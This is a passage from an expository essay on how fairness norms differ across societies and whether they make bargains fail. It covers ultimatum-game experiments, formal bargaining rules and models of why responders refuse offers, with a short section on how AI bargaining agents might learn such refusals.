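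The Chinese figure is the most striking and probably the least secure. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that many Chinese spectators dislike interfering with other people's pay, which would look like a preference for inequality when one worker starts with everything. They ran the experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, starting some from a split of 12 to 0 and others from 7 to 5. The Chinese students left the split alone more often than the French in both cases. Among those who changed it, the Chinese students clearly distinguished luck from merit, and from the 12 to 0 split they gave the losing worker about as much as the French did.

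This is suggestive, but a sincere libertarian would also leave both splits alone, so excluding everyone who changed nothing also excludes the libertarians and makes the remaining group look more meritocratic. The students' family backgrounds are better evidence. The reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business, which would be surprising if it came from a belief in free markets. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) also describes a survey in which Chinese respondents rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck, and Americans gave similar ratings. The 71% therefore probably overstates how many Chinese people hold the libertarian principle, though it is hard to tell by how much.

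Some of the difference may also come from how people understand words such as "luck". Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the global study, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and think everything that happens has a meaning. They may not see a lottery win as an accident.

### A spectator is not a bargainer

Unlike spectators, bargainers can be refused and have their own money at stake, and that stake changes what people do. Almås and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of Norwegian 15-year-olds had each earned 50 kroner, and one of them then divided the 100 kroner as he or she liked. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians should all choose 50 for each, because the two had earned the same amount. Self-interest led the teenagers to give away less than half on average, although closer to half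 than to nothing.

When the principles recommend different divisions, self-interest can more easily influence which one a bargainer defends. Ana can sincerely defend 60 and Ben can sincerely defend 70 without either feeling selfish. Almås and colleagues also point to evidence that people's beliefs about the causes of inequality tend to suit their own position. Bargaining may therefore produce more conflict between principles than the spectators' answers suggest. It could also produce less, since a bargainer who loses money by holding out has a reason to compromise that a spectator lacks. The sixty-country study can't show which effect is larger, because none of its spectators bargained.

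### Four rules and two possible agreements

Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians disagree about how the origin of earnings should affect their division. Game theorists usually ignore that history and compare agreements only by the parties' payoffs. Let *v₁* and *v₂* be the two parties' payoffs from an agreement, and *d₁* and *d₂* their payoffs at the disagreement point.

The utilitarian rule selects the agreement with the largest total payoff, *v₁* + *v₂*. The egalitarian rule selects the Pareto-optimal agreement that makes the smaller of the two payoffs as large as possible. The Nash rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a fourth rule in 1975. It gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gains, *b₁* and *b₂*, and makes that fraction as large as possible.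 Each party's best possible gain is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than no deal.

Stastny and colleagues use a small game in which such rules conflict. Two players each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both players prefer either agreement to a mismatch, but the first prefers (4, 1) and the second prefers (2, 2).

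The utilitarian rule selects (4, 1), because 5 is more than 4. The egalitarian rule selects (2, 2), because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash rule is indifferent between the two, since 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 are both 4, but the players can do better by this rule if they agree to toss a coin. If (4, 1) comes up with probability *p*, the first player expects 2 + 2*p* and the second expects 2 − *p*. The product of the two is

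(2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*²,

which is largest at *p* = ½. A fair coin therefore gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also recommends the fair coin here. The most the players could hope for is 4 and 2, and the coin gives each of them three quarters of that.

Those last two rules give the same division here only because of the particular numbers. If the first player's 4 is changed to 10, each of the four rules gives a different division, as the last column of this table shows.

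| Rule | What it requires | Choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2) | Choice between (10, 1) and (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest *v₁* + *v₂* | (4, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Egalitarian | largest value of the smaller payoff | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Nash | largest (*v₁* − *d₁*) × (*v₂* − *d₂*) | fair coin, (3, 1.5) | weighted coin, (9, 1.1) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | largest equal value of (*v₁* − *d₁*) / (*b₁* − *d₁*) and (*v₂* − *d₂*) / (*b₂* − *d₂*) | fair coin, (3, 1.5) | weighted coin, (6.9, 1.4) |

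If the first player follows the utilitarian rule and the second follows the egalitarian rule, the first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues attribute this deadlock to normative disagreement, meaning that the parties apply different fairness principles when choosing among mutually beneficial agreements. Greed does not explain the deadlock, because the players also get nothing if they swap principles. The first then chooses S and the second chooses B, so each chooses the option that is better for the other.

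Repeating the game does not help if neither player adapts. Stastny and colleagues add a test for deviations to the usual two parts of a norm, a rule and a sanction. One norm in the repeated game is "always play B, and if the other player deviates, keep playing B". Another is the same with S in place of B. When players with these two norms meet, each follows its own norm and sees the other deviate in every round. The punishment each norm prescribes is to keep playing the same action, so neither player changes what it does. The later results on agents trained with such rules depend on whether the agents can get out of this loop.

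A shared coin toss would let the two players avoid a mismatch, but only if both trust the same coin. If each player tosses a coin privately, they mismatch half the time, and their expected payoffs are only 1.5 and 0.75.

Side payments would do better still. If the payoffs are in dollars and the players can make a binding promise, they can choose B together and the first can pay the second $1.50, leaving each with $2.50. This satisfies the egalitarian rule, because both get more than $2, and the utilitarian rule, because the total is still $5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules recommend the same division once the players can transfer money freely. Haggling over a price works the same way, because each dollar off the price moves a dollar from the seller to the buyer. When two agents bargain only over a price and both know what the goods are worth to each side, these four rules give them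 no reason to disagree. They are more likely to disagree when they bargain over delivery dates, working conditions or who gets which task, where one side's gain does not match the other's loss.

That reassurance does not cover disagreements about merit, because none of the four formulas includes a term for who wove the baskets. A seller who wants to be rewarded for years of careful maintenance can still disagree with a buyer who wants to split the difference.

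### What an equal split hides

A bargaining problem is symmetric if, whenever the payoffs (*a*, *b*) are possible, (*b*, *a*) is possible too. Suppose the two agreements on offer are (3, 2) and (2, 3). Both have the same total and the same smaller payoff, and a fair coin toss between them gives each player 2.5 on average. The utilitarian rule allows the coin toss, and the other three rules all select it. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial rule, meaning every rule that ignores which player is which, allows it in a symmetric problem. Two players with different principles can therefore play such a game for years, tossing a coin each time, without learning that they disagree.

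In an asymmetric problem, no such common answer needs to exist, but one sometimes does. For example, (15, 10) has a larger total, minimum and product than (1, 11), and a player who held out for (1, 11) could not appeal to any impartial principle. The parties can therefore tell a difference of principle from plain greed, at least in the clearest cases.

Whether a game is symmetric can also depend on how the payoffs are measured. If we measure the first player's payoffs in the original game in a unit twice as large, (4, 1) and (2, 2) become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The game is now symmetric, and a fair coin satisfies all four rules. The coin already satisfied the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, because a change of units does not affect them. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules compare one player's gains directly with the other's, so they need a common unit, which is available for dollars but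 not for satisfaction. Two parties who seem to disagree about fairness may therefore disagree about how much each party's gains should count.

The ultimatum game conceals these differences because it is symmetric in the relevant ways. Only one player makes the offer, but any division of the money could be reversed, and a dollar is worth the same to both. Neither player has earned anything, so, as Almås and colleagues note, egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians all consider an equal split fair. A proposer who offers half might hold any of these principles, or might only fear a refusal.

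A small change to the game would show how the principles differ. Suppose the players divide 100 chips and cannot trade chips or money afterwards. The experimenter will buy back each chip for $3 from the proposer but only $1 from the responder. The utilitarian rule gives every chip to the proposer, for a total of $300. The egalitarian rule gives the proposer 25 chips and the responder 75, so that each gets $75. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each player 50 chips, worth $150 to the proposer and $50 to the responder. A proposer who thinks in chips will offer 50 and feel generous, while a responder who thinks in dollars will see an offer of a quarter of the money. If the responder demands 70 chips, the proposer will think the responder greedy, though the same two people might have agreed at once on an equal split in the ordinary game.

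The gap of about ten percentage points between typical ultimatum offers in large market societies is therefore a poor guide to bargains in which one side worked harder, was luckier or values the goods more. The spectators' decisions are better evidence for those bargains, and they differ much more.

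## Why people refuse unfair offers

A responder who turns down 20 units out of 100 gives up 20 to deny the proposer 80. Researchers agree that people do this but disagree about why, and the reason matters when the two sides hold different norms. Responders who dislike getting less than the other player will refuse a low offer whatever the proposer meant by it. If they refuse because they feel insulted, they may accept 25 from a proposer who honestly thought it was fair. If they refuse to look tough, they should accept low offers when nobody will find out.

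### Dislike of inequality

The best-known model comes from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). A player who gets *x* while the other gets *y* has the utility

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The weight *a* measures envy, or how much the player minds being behind, and *b* measures how much the player minds being ahead. Both weights are zero for a selfish player. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0 and less than 1, and that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, so *b* is at most *a*.

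Suppose a proposer offers a share *s* of the money, with *s* below one half. The responder would get *s*, the proposer would get 1 − *s*, and the gap between them would be 1 − 2*s*. Accepting therefore gives the responder a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Refusing leaves both players with nothing, for a utility of zero. The responder accepts if

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*).

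A responder with *a* = 0.5 accepts 25% or more, and one with *a* = 2 accepts 40% or more. The minimum stays below 50% however large *a* becomes. The same weights determine how much a player will pay to hurt someone who is ahead. With *a* = 0.5, the player will give up $1 if this costs the other at least $3. Refusing 25 units out of 100 costs the responder 25 and the proposer 75, which is the same 1:3 ratio.

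The model can't explain why some Au and Gnau players refused offers above half. Accepting such an offer gives a utility of *s* − *b*(2*s* − 1), which is positive for every *b* below 1, so the responder should always accept. To refuse 60% of the money, a responder would need a *b* above 3. Even someone with a *b* of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

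Henrich and colleagues suggested that a fear of gift debts might explain these refusals. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students* gives another possible reason, a dislike of inequality even in one's own favour. If *b* is above 3 and *a* is at least as large, a responder with this dislike should also refuse any offer below 43%, while someone who only fears a debt could accept 20%.

Dislike of inequality still explains a good deal. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) tested whether it could explain why fifteen societies differed in how they played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a game in which an onlooker can punish. They reasoned that if proposers and responders are drawn at random from the same population, any preference that appears in refusals should also appear in offers. A model with a single weight for inequality passed most of their tests. It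 did less well where uncertainty or a wish for vengeance seems to have affected play, and a few people apparently used the games to show off.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, both parties measure inequality from an equal split, so the least each will accept is less than half, and bargains fail only when a proposer misjudges the responder's minimum. Fehr and Schmidt chose this standard because players enter the laboratory as equals, and they acknowledge that people elsewhere may compare themselves with others differently.

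We can extend the model to such cases by replacing one half with the share *f* that a party thinks it deserves. The shortfall 1 − 2*s* is 2(½ − *s*), so it becomes 2(*f* − *s*), and the minimum becomes

*f* × 2*a* / (1 + 2*a*).

A party with *a* = 2 will accept as little as four fifths of what it thinks it deserves, and one with *a* = 4 as little as eight ninths. Suppose two parties each think they deserve 60 units out of 100. If *a* is 2 for both, each will accept 48, so they can agree. If *a* is 4 for both, each wants at least 53, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both.

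### What the proposer could have done

Whether people refuse a low offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered, not only on the payoffs. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) by giving proposers just two options, one of which was to offer the responder $2 out of $10. According to Fehr and Schmidt's review, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories* (2006), 45% of responders refused the $2 when the proposer could have offered an equal split, but only 9% refused it when the alternative was to offer nothing.

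Experimenters can also let a computer choose the offer. In a 1995 study by Blount, responders were willing to accept lower offers from a random device than from a human proposer. They were not willing to accept lower offers from a disinterested third party, which is puzzling because that person was not being greedy either. The study was flawed because many participants decided as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count, and in one treatment the experimenters invented the proposals and paid everyone a flat fee. A later experiment by Offerman avoided these problems and found that people were 67% more likely to reduce another player's payoff after a deliberate low offer than after a computer's. Some people still punished the player who benefited from a computer's choice, so intention does not fully explain why people punish.

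Another experiment in the same review removed the equalising effect of a refusal. Proposers could again offer $5 or $2 out of $10, but a refusal now cost each player $2 instead of leaving both with nothing. A responder who refused the $2 got nothing and the proposer kept $6, so the gap between them was still $6. Someone who only disliked inequality would never give up $2 for that result, yet 19% refused, compared with 56% in the ordinary game. About a third of the ordinary refusals therefore seem to come from a wish to punish. The true share may be larger, because refusing $2 cost the proposer only $2 in the modified game, compared with $8 in the ordinary one.

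Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to rate how kind or unkind various offers were, from −100 to +100. An offer of 2 francs out of 10 scored −72 when the person making it could have chosen any division, −32 when she had no choice, and −9 when she could have offered less but not more. The students apparently gave some credit to a person who offered as much as she could.

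Falk and Fischbacher express this pattern as a formula. An offer's kindness is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how intentional the offer was. If the responder gets 2 francs and the proposer gets 8, a fully intentional offer has a factor of 1 and a kindness of 2 − 8 = −6. If the students' ratings are proportional to kindness, the factor for a forced offer is 32/72, or about 0.44.

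Suppose a proposer offers 25%, the usual offer in their population, to a responder who is used to 50%. The proposer could have offered more, so the offer looks greedy to a responder who assumes that everyone shares the 50% norm. A responder who knows the proposer's custom has less reason to take offence. Kagel, Kim and Moser ran an experiment close to this case, in which proposers divided 100 chips. In one treatment, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Responders refused unequal divisions of the money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value, so they evidently treated ignorance as a partial excuse.

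The excuse works only if the responder believes it, and a greedy proposer has good reason to lie about following a foreign custom. First impressions may also be hard to undo. In Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, players enjoy being kind to those they expect to be kind and hurting those they expect to be hostile. When the stakes are small enough, mutual kindness and mutual hostility are both equilibria, because each expectation is self-fulfilling. Two strangers who misread each other's norms could easily start in the hostile equilibrium.

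### What the responder expected

A responder may also refuse an offer because it is lower than usual. In a 2009 experiment by Sanfey, people told to expect fair offers refused significantly more often than those told to expect unfair ones, although both groups received identical offers. Neither the payoffs nor the proposers' intentions explain this difference very well.

*Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (Vavra, Chang and Sanfey, 2018) looked at how expectations change refusals. Its 62 participants in the Netherlands each played 180 rounds as responder, each with €20 to divide and supposedly a new proposer. The proposers came from four groups, and participants saw a chart of what each group had offered before. The average past offer was high in two groups and low in the other two. Within each pair, one group's offers were all similar and the other's varied widely.

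The average offer that participants expected shifted the minimum they would accept. In the main statistical model, each extra euro raised the log-odds of acceptance by 2.01, while expecting a high instead of a low average reduced them by about 1.76. Expecting a high average therefore had the same effect as making the offer about 90 cents smaller, or roughly 4% of the sum. The spread of past offers affected how strictly participants applied their minimum. When they expected offers to vary, they accepted more of the very low ones, such as €3, especially if the average was high.

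A shift of 4% of the sum is small next to the differences between societies, but it is an average across people who behaved differently. Half of the participants clearly responded to the charts, 39% refused some offers without showing a detectable response, and 11% accepted every offer. The 39% may include people with weak expectations, since participants were counted as responding only if the fit improved by a large amount. But the chart was on the screen with every offer, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

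Before they saw any charts, participants expected an average offer of €8.50, or about 43% of the sum. That is close to what student proposers actually offer, so people seem to have fairly accurate expectations of local behaviour. A traveller would have the same expectations in a place where they are wrong. A responder who expects 43% and meets a proposer from a population where 25% is the usual offer will be disappointed and may well refuse.

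This disappointment should fade as the responder learns what proposers there usually offer. Vavra and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which the average offer changed halfway through, and people updated their expectations as they went along. If expectations drive refusals, a clash of norms should cause more refusals early in a relationship than later. A responder who knows that partners come from many different places should also be more tolerant from the start, because they will expect a wide range of offers.

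### Anger and spite

Refusing may also be a way to hurt someone who has hurt you. In 2011 Frank Marlowe, an anthropologist who had run the games among the Hadza, and his colleagues compared second-party punishment in the cross-cultural experiments, where a responder refuses an offer, with third-party punishment, where an onlooker pays to fine another player.

People in small societies were less generous in the dictator game than people in large ones, but they were no less prone to punish someone who had hurt them directly (second-party punishment). They were also more willing to punish for themselves than for a stranger, whereas people in large societies were more likely to punish as onlookers than as victims. Marlowe and colleagues conclude that "spiteful" punishment by victims, driven by anger, is more universal than punishment by onlookers and is enough to explain how human cooperation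 began.

The large-society result is surprising given what punishment cost. An onlooker gave up 10% of the sum to take 30% from the divider, whereas a responder who refused an offer of 10% gave up the same amount to take 90% from the proposer. Anger alone would favour refusing the offer, since it took three times as much for the same cost. The claim about small societies also fits poorly with Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues' finding that minimum acceptable offers rise with community size. The games recorded people's choices but not their feelings, so the anger is an inference.

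Economists model spite more simply, as a negative weight on the other player's money. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner (2001) fitted such a model, with an added term for uncertainty, to data from the four-country experiment by Roth and colleagues. Responders put a negative weight on proposers' earnings in all four countries, and the weight was larger in the United States and Slovenia than in Israel and Japan. In the first two countries, proposers also put a negative weight on responders' earnings.

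If we leave out uncertainty and call the size of the weight *c*, a responder accepts a share *s* when *s* is at least *c*(1 − *s*), which gives a minimum of *c* / (1 + *c*). A weight of one third gives a minimum of 25%, and two thirds gives 40%. The inequality model gives the same minimums for *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, so we cannot tell from a refused offer whether the responder was envious or spiteful. The two motives lead to different behavior when the responder is ahead, because an envious responder then has no reason to hurt the other person, while a spiteful one would still do it if it cost little enough.

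Explaining to a spiteful responder that an offer follows a foreign custom doesn't help, because the responder objects to how much the proposer earns, not to how the proposer arrived at the offer. A larger offer does help. Anger is probably closer to a response to intentions, since people are usually angry about things they think were done on purpose. An explanation may therefore calm an angry responder.

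### Reputation and habit

In ordinary life, refusing a bad offer can lead to better ones later. Suppose a responder expects to deal with the same proposer ten times and to be offered 20 units each time. If a single refusal raises the remaining nine offers to 40, the responder gives up 20 units and gains 180. *Punishment*, a review of the evolutionary literature, describes how bystanders who see someone punish a cheat may also be less likely to cheat the punisher.

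Falk and Fischbacher distinguish reciprocity from refusing for the sake of future rewards. Someone with only the second motive should accept any offer in an anonymous game played once, but many people refuse there too. One reply is that people bring habits from daily life, where they usually do meet again, and that making the game anonymous and unrepeated doesn't remove those habits.

Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that when onlookers did not know how a wrongdoer would treat them, they inferred it from how that person had treated somebody else, and these inferences predicted whether they punished. When they had information about how the wrongdoer would treat them, their punishment depended on that instead. Much of what looks like concern for strangers may therefore be self-protection.

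An urge to refuse can benefit a responder who never calculates anything. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that evolution can favour "rationally irrational" behaviour in the ultimatum game, including anger and vengefulness. Suppose one responder refuses anything below 40, while another accepts everything. Proposers who know whom they are facing offer 40 to the first and 1 to the second, and proposers who do not know offer 20 to both. If a fraction *q* of proposers know, the stubborn responder earns 40*q* on average and the easy one earns *q* + 20(1 − *q*). The stubborn responder earns more once *q* is above about 0.34, even though each refusal loses money.

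When two parties with different norms deal with each other repeatedly and care about their reputations, each has a reason to make the other adapt. A responder used to offers of 50 may refuse several offers of 25 to get the proposer to offer more, while the proposer keeps offering 25 to get the responder to accept less. They might settle after a few costly rounds or continue much longer, depending on how much future business each expects. If the refusals are only a habit, the responder should find them easier to abandon, at least once they start to cost real money.

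### Higher stakes and more practice

Fehr and Schmidt collected experiments that each varied the stakes within one country. In Indonesia, the largest stake was worth three months' income to the players.

| Country | Sum to divide | Games | Offers below 20% | Offers of 40 to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 0% | 66% |
| Indonesia | 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 5% | 57% |
| United States | $10 | 24 | 0% | 83% |
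| United States | $100 | 27 | 4% | 74% |
| Slovakia | 60 crowns | 240 | 0.4% (below 25%) | 75% |
| Slovakia | 1,500 crowns | 250 | 8% (below 25%) | 69% |

Higher stakes made proposers slightly less generous in all three countries, though most still offered close to half. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that the usual pattern, including frequent refusals of low offers, holds at large stakes. The table only weakly supports the claim about refusals, because it includes too few low offers to estimate a refusal rate. Proposers made about two offers below 20% when dividing three months' income, and one when dividing $100.

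Vavra and colleagues cite a later experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011) in which responders did accept low offers more often when the stakes were large. The inequality model does not predict this, because its formula, *a* / (1 + 2*a*), does not include the size of the sum. A responder who refuses 20% of $10 should also refuse 20% of a year's pay. In Rabin's model, the pleasure of hurting a hostile player has an upper limit, so a large enough sum outweighs it. Vavra and colleagues suggest that people may expect lower offers when more money is at stake.

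Practice has its clearest effect when responders compete. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere had one proposer offer a share of 50 French francs to several responders at once, and a random draw picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, the lowest offer responders would accept averaged less than 5% of the sum, 71% would accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. This is one small study, and it does not separate practice from competition, but the fall is far larger than anything in the table.

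In Fehr and Schmidt's model, even envious responders accept low offers when they compete with other responders. In the two-player game, a responder can prevent the unequal outcome by refusing. With several responders, refusing doesn't prevent it if somebody else accepts, and the one who refuses only misses a chance of being paid. A single selfish responder is therefore enough to bring the equilibrium offer down to zero.

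Competition between proposers has the opposite effect on the price. In the same four countries, Roth and colleagues had nine proposers bid for one responder's agreement. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically everything in every country. Refusal rates in the two-player game were higher in Slovenia and the United States than in Japan and Israel, but these differences in norms did not affect the price in the market.

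### What an AI agent would need

A minimum acceptable offer is probably the easiest of these for an AI agent to acquire. A language model that has read many accounts of people refusing 20% could learn to refuse 20% itself, without any dislike of inequality. It could also learn from text which offers are typical and refuse any that are far lower. If the agent also revised its expectations as offers came in, as people seem to do, it would become easier to deal with over time, unlike an agent that had learned only a fixed minimum.

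An agent that dislikes inequality has to compare the other side's gain with its user's, which it must treat as its own. In the ultimatum game both gains are known, but an agent buying a bicycle for its user usually doesn't know what the seller would gain from the sale. An agent that responds to intentions needs to know more, including what the other side could have offered and what it knew at the time. When the other side is also a program, it is unclear whether the offer reflects anyone's intentions. People refuse unfair offers less often when a computer makes them, so an agent that copied people closely might be more lenient with other agents than with humans.

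A model trained on human text might not acquire anger from it. The model can write an indignant refusal because its training data contains many of them, without having a motive that would make it give up its user's money. If the indignation is only a style of writing, an instruction to get the best price should be enough to stop the refusals. If they continue after such an instruction and at high stakes, something more than style is producing them.

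An AI agent could learn to care about its reputation without any human data. Any agent that bargains repeatedly with the same counterparts, and is trained to maximize long-run earnings, could discover that refusing an offer now brings better offers later. Two agents without any fairness norm could then refuse each other's offers only to earn more in the long run. Their failed bargains would look like a clash of norms, but the refusals should stop once the counterpart has no memory of earlier rounds and no way to tell others about the refusal.

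## What happens when people with different norms bargain

Nearly all of the experiments described so far paired people with members of their own society. Machiguenga villagers divided money with other Machiguenga villagers, and students in Tokyo with other students in Tokyo. These games show that norms differ between societies, but they cannot support the argument's third premise, that the difference makes bargains fail, because most players never faced anyone with a different norm.

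### Offers that suit local responders

A population that makes lower offers does not necessarily have more refusals. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment in which proposers in Tokyo offered less than proposers in Pittsburgh, yet responders in Tokyo also refused less often. They apparently expected less, so the lower offers did not offend them. Offers in all four cities were between 40 and 50%, according to *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior?* (Buchan, Croson and Johnson, 2004).

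A proposer from Tokyo who made the usual Tokyo offer in Pittsburgh would lose this advantage, though the loss would probably be small because the two cities' norms are so close. A proposer from Pittsburgh who made the usual Pittsburgh offer in Tokyo would pay a little more than necessary.

When Roth's team had proposers compete for one responder in the same four cities, prices ended up the same in every city. This suggests that the differences in bargaining didn't come from bad translation or careless experimenters, which should have distorted the market as well. The market result also limits the third premise, because a clash of norms can block a deal only when the two parties have nobody better to turn to. When proposers compete, the responder takes the best offer, and what the other proposers consider fair hardly matters.

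### A Machiguenga proposer and a Hadza responder

Norms differ more between small-scale societies, and the fifteen-society data allow a rough estimate of what would happen if members of two of them bargained with each other. Machiguenga proposers made ten offers of 20% or less, and Machiguenga responders refused one. Hadza responders refused 9 of the 21 such offers they received from other Hadza, or 43%. At that rate, they would refuse about four of the ten Machiguenga offers.

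This estimate assumes that Hadza responders would not care where a proposer came from, and that Machiguenga proposers would not raise their offers for a stranger. It also treats all offers of 20% or less the same. The most common low offer was 15% among the Machiguenga and 20% among the Hadza, so the true number of refusals might be higher. The samples are also small. The Hadza refusal rate is based on only 21 offers and could plausibly range from about 22% to 66%, which would mean between two and seven refusals out of ten.

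The difference between four refusals and one supports the third premise less strongly than it seems to, because it leaves out the larger offers and the reverse pairing. Hadza responders also refused 4 of the 34 larger offers they received. At these rates they would refuse between five and six of all 21 Machiguenga offers, or about 27%. Machiguenga responders refused only 5% of those offers, but Hadza responders refused 24% of the offers they received from each other. With the roles reversed, Machiguenga responders would refuse only about 4% of Hadza offers. Machiguenga proposers would therefore do much worse in mixed pairings and Hadza proposers much better, but the total number of failed deals would barely change. The two mixed pairings would fail 15% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the two same-society pairings.

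Some algebra shows when mixing does increase the total. Suppose a fraction *l₁* of the first group's offers are low, and its responders refuse a fraction *r₁* of low offers. Call the same fractions *l₂* and *r₂* in the second group. If we ignore refusals of larger offers, the average refusal rate in the two mixed pairings exceeds the average in the two same-group pairings by

½ × (*l₁* − *l₂*) × (*r₂* − *r₁*).

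Mixing therefore increases refusals only if the group that makes more low offers is also more willing to accept them. The Hadza make nearly as many low offers as the Machiguenga but are much less willing to accept them, so the formula gives an increase of only about 1.5 percentage points.

The increase in failed games is larger when each group's offers suit its own responders. In the two invented populations that illustrated the third premise, nobody refuses an offer from their own side, but half of all mixed games fail. The increase for American students and the Machiguenga is somewhere in between. Students make almost no offers of 20% or less and refuse about half of those they receive, which gives an increase of about 10 percentage points. The real increase might be larger, because students would also refuse some Machiguenga offers of 25 or 30%.

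### How much room offers leave

Proposers may also avoid some clashes by offering more than they need to. Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would earn a proposer the most money in each society, given how often responders there refused different amounts. The average offer was above this estimate in every society where they could calculate it, and clearly above it in about half.

The estimates were uncertain because there were few refusals, so the researchers redrew the data at random 1,000 times and recalculated the best offer each time. The table compares the average offer in six societies with the highest of those 1,000 estimates, which is what a very pessimistic proposer might believe.

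| Society | Average offer | Most pessimistic estimate of the best offer |
|---|---|---|
| Shona | 44% | 40% |
| Orma | 43% | 40% |
| Achuar | 42% | 30% |
| Sangu herders | 41% | 33% |
| Mapuche | 33.5% | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 25% |

Each society's average offer meets the pessimistic estimate for its own responders. If we match each society's proposers with responders from each of the other five, the average offer is still high enough in 23 of the 30 combinations. Five of the seven failures involve Machiguenga proposers, whose average offer barely meets the estimate for their own responders and is too low for every other society. The other two involve Mapuche proposers.

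The comparison understates how often responders would refuse offers in mixed bargaining, for two reasons. First, an average hides the proposers who offer much less than their neighbours, and responders refuse those low offers. Second, the best offer is the one that earns the proposer the most money, and it may still carry some risk of refusal. Hadza proposers came close to maximising their income, yet Hadza responders refused nearly a quarter of their offers.

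The size of the margin in a mixed pair depends on why proposers leave one. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the margin well. Even the Shona offers, which require the least extreme risk aversion, would imply that a player is indifferent between 4 cents for certain and a gamble worth $4.50 on average. The researchers also measured risk attitudes directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu, and found that players in both groups liked risk.

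Henrich and colleagues suggest that proposers offer more to be safe because they do not know how likely a refusal is. Proposers could also offer more to avoid conflict or an awkward insult. If uncertainty is the reason, they should leave a wider margin with strangers whose customs they do not know, and mixed pairs would fail less often than the calculations predict. But a proposer who wrongly assumes that everyone shares the local norm would not feel this uncertainty.

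### Experiments with mixed pairs

The games in Conambo, Ecuador, provide a small test with real players, because random pairing matched some Achuar with Quichua. The two groups' average offers differed by 18 percentage points, yet responders refused only 2 of 29 offers, and both refusals came from Achuar. This is an easy case, since neighbours who often intermarry presumably know each other's customs.

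In *Do cultures clash?* (Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007), Malaysian Chinese and British participants played the ultimatum game with compatriots and with members of the other group. The two nationalities behaved differently in both settings. *An Economic Anatomy of Culture* (Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2005; journal version 2009) reports figures for 366 players in Malaysia and Britain. In the cross-national games, players knew their partner came from the other national group.

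Malaysian proposers offered 46.3% on average and British proposers 44.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. Among the Malaysians, 74% offered exactly half, compared with 58% of the British. Malaysian and British responders refused offers at about the same rate (11.6% and 12.4%).

These figures combine same-nation and cross-national games, so they do not give a separate refusal rate for mixed pairs, but they do limit how high it could have been. Responders refused about 22 of 183 offers, or 12%. If half of the pairs were mixed and every refusal came from a mixed pair, about three quarters of the mixed pairs would still have agreed. The overall refusal rate is also below the 16% average that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across 25 countries, where most players faced compatriots.

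This is weak evidence about larger differences, since the two groups' average offers were only two percentage points apart. The players had also volunteered for a study in English, often at universities, and some were living in the other group's country, so they probably knew more than most people about how that group behaves.

A different design comes closer to testing the third premise. In *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008) connected 243 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine over the internet to play in groups of three. A proposer divided 80 or 120 tokens among herself, a responder and a third player who had no say. If the responder refused, all three got nothing. The responder saw the two shares the proposer gave away but not the total, so a proposer could sometimes hide that she had kept a large share.

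In some groups, all three players came from the University of Jena. In others, they came from three German cities, or from Germany, Israel and Palestine. Each player knew which university the others attended. The table shows how many groups reached a deal, calculated from the efficiency figures that Goerg and colleagues report.

| Where the three players came from | Groups | Deals |
|---|---|---|
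| Jena only | 9 | 9 |
| Berlin, Bonn and Jena | 36 | 31 |
| Germany, Israel and Palestine | 36 | 33 |

The international groups failed slightly less often than the groups from three German cities, but the difference between three failures and five is too small to be meaningful. Nine groups from Jena are also too few for a good baseline. Still, if nationality had been a serious obstacle to agreement, the international groups should have done noticeably worse than the German ones.

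The rules may have made agreement easier. Players chose how they would act as proposer and as responder before they learned their role, which probably encouraged them to consider both sides. They also had to pick from a fixed list of divisions, so proposers who wanted slightly more than an equal share could not always choose it. Goerg and colleagues think some of them settled for an equal split instead.

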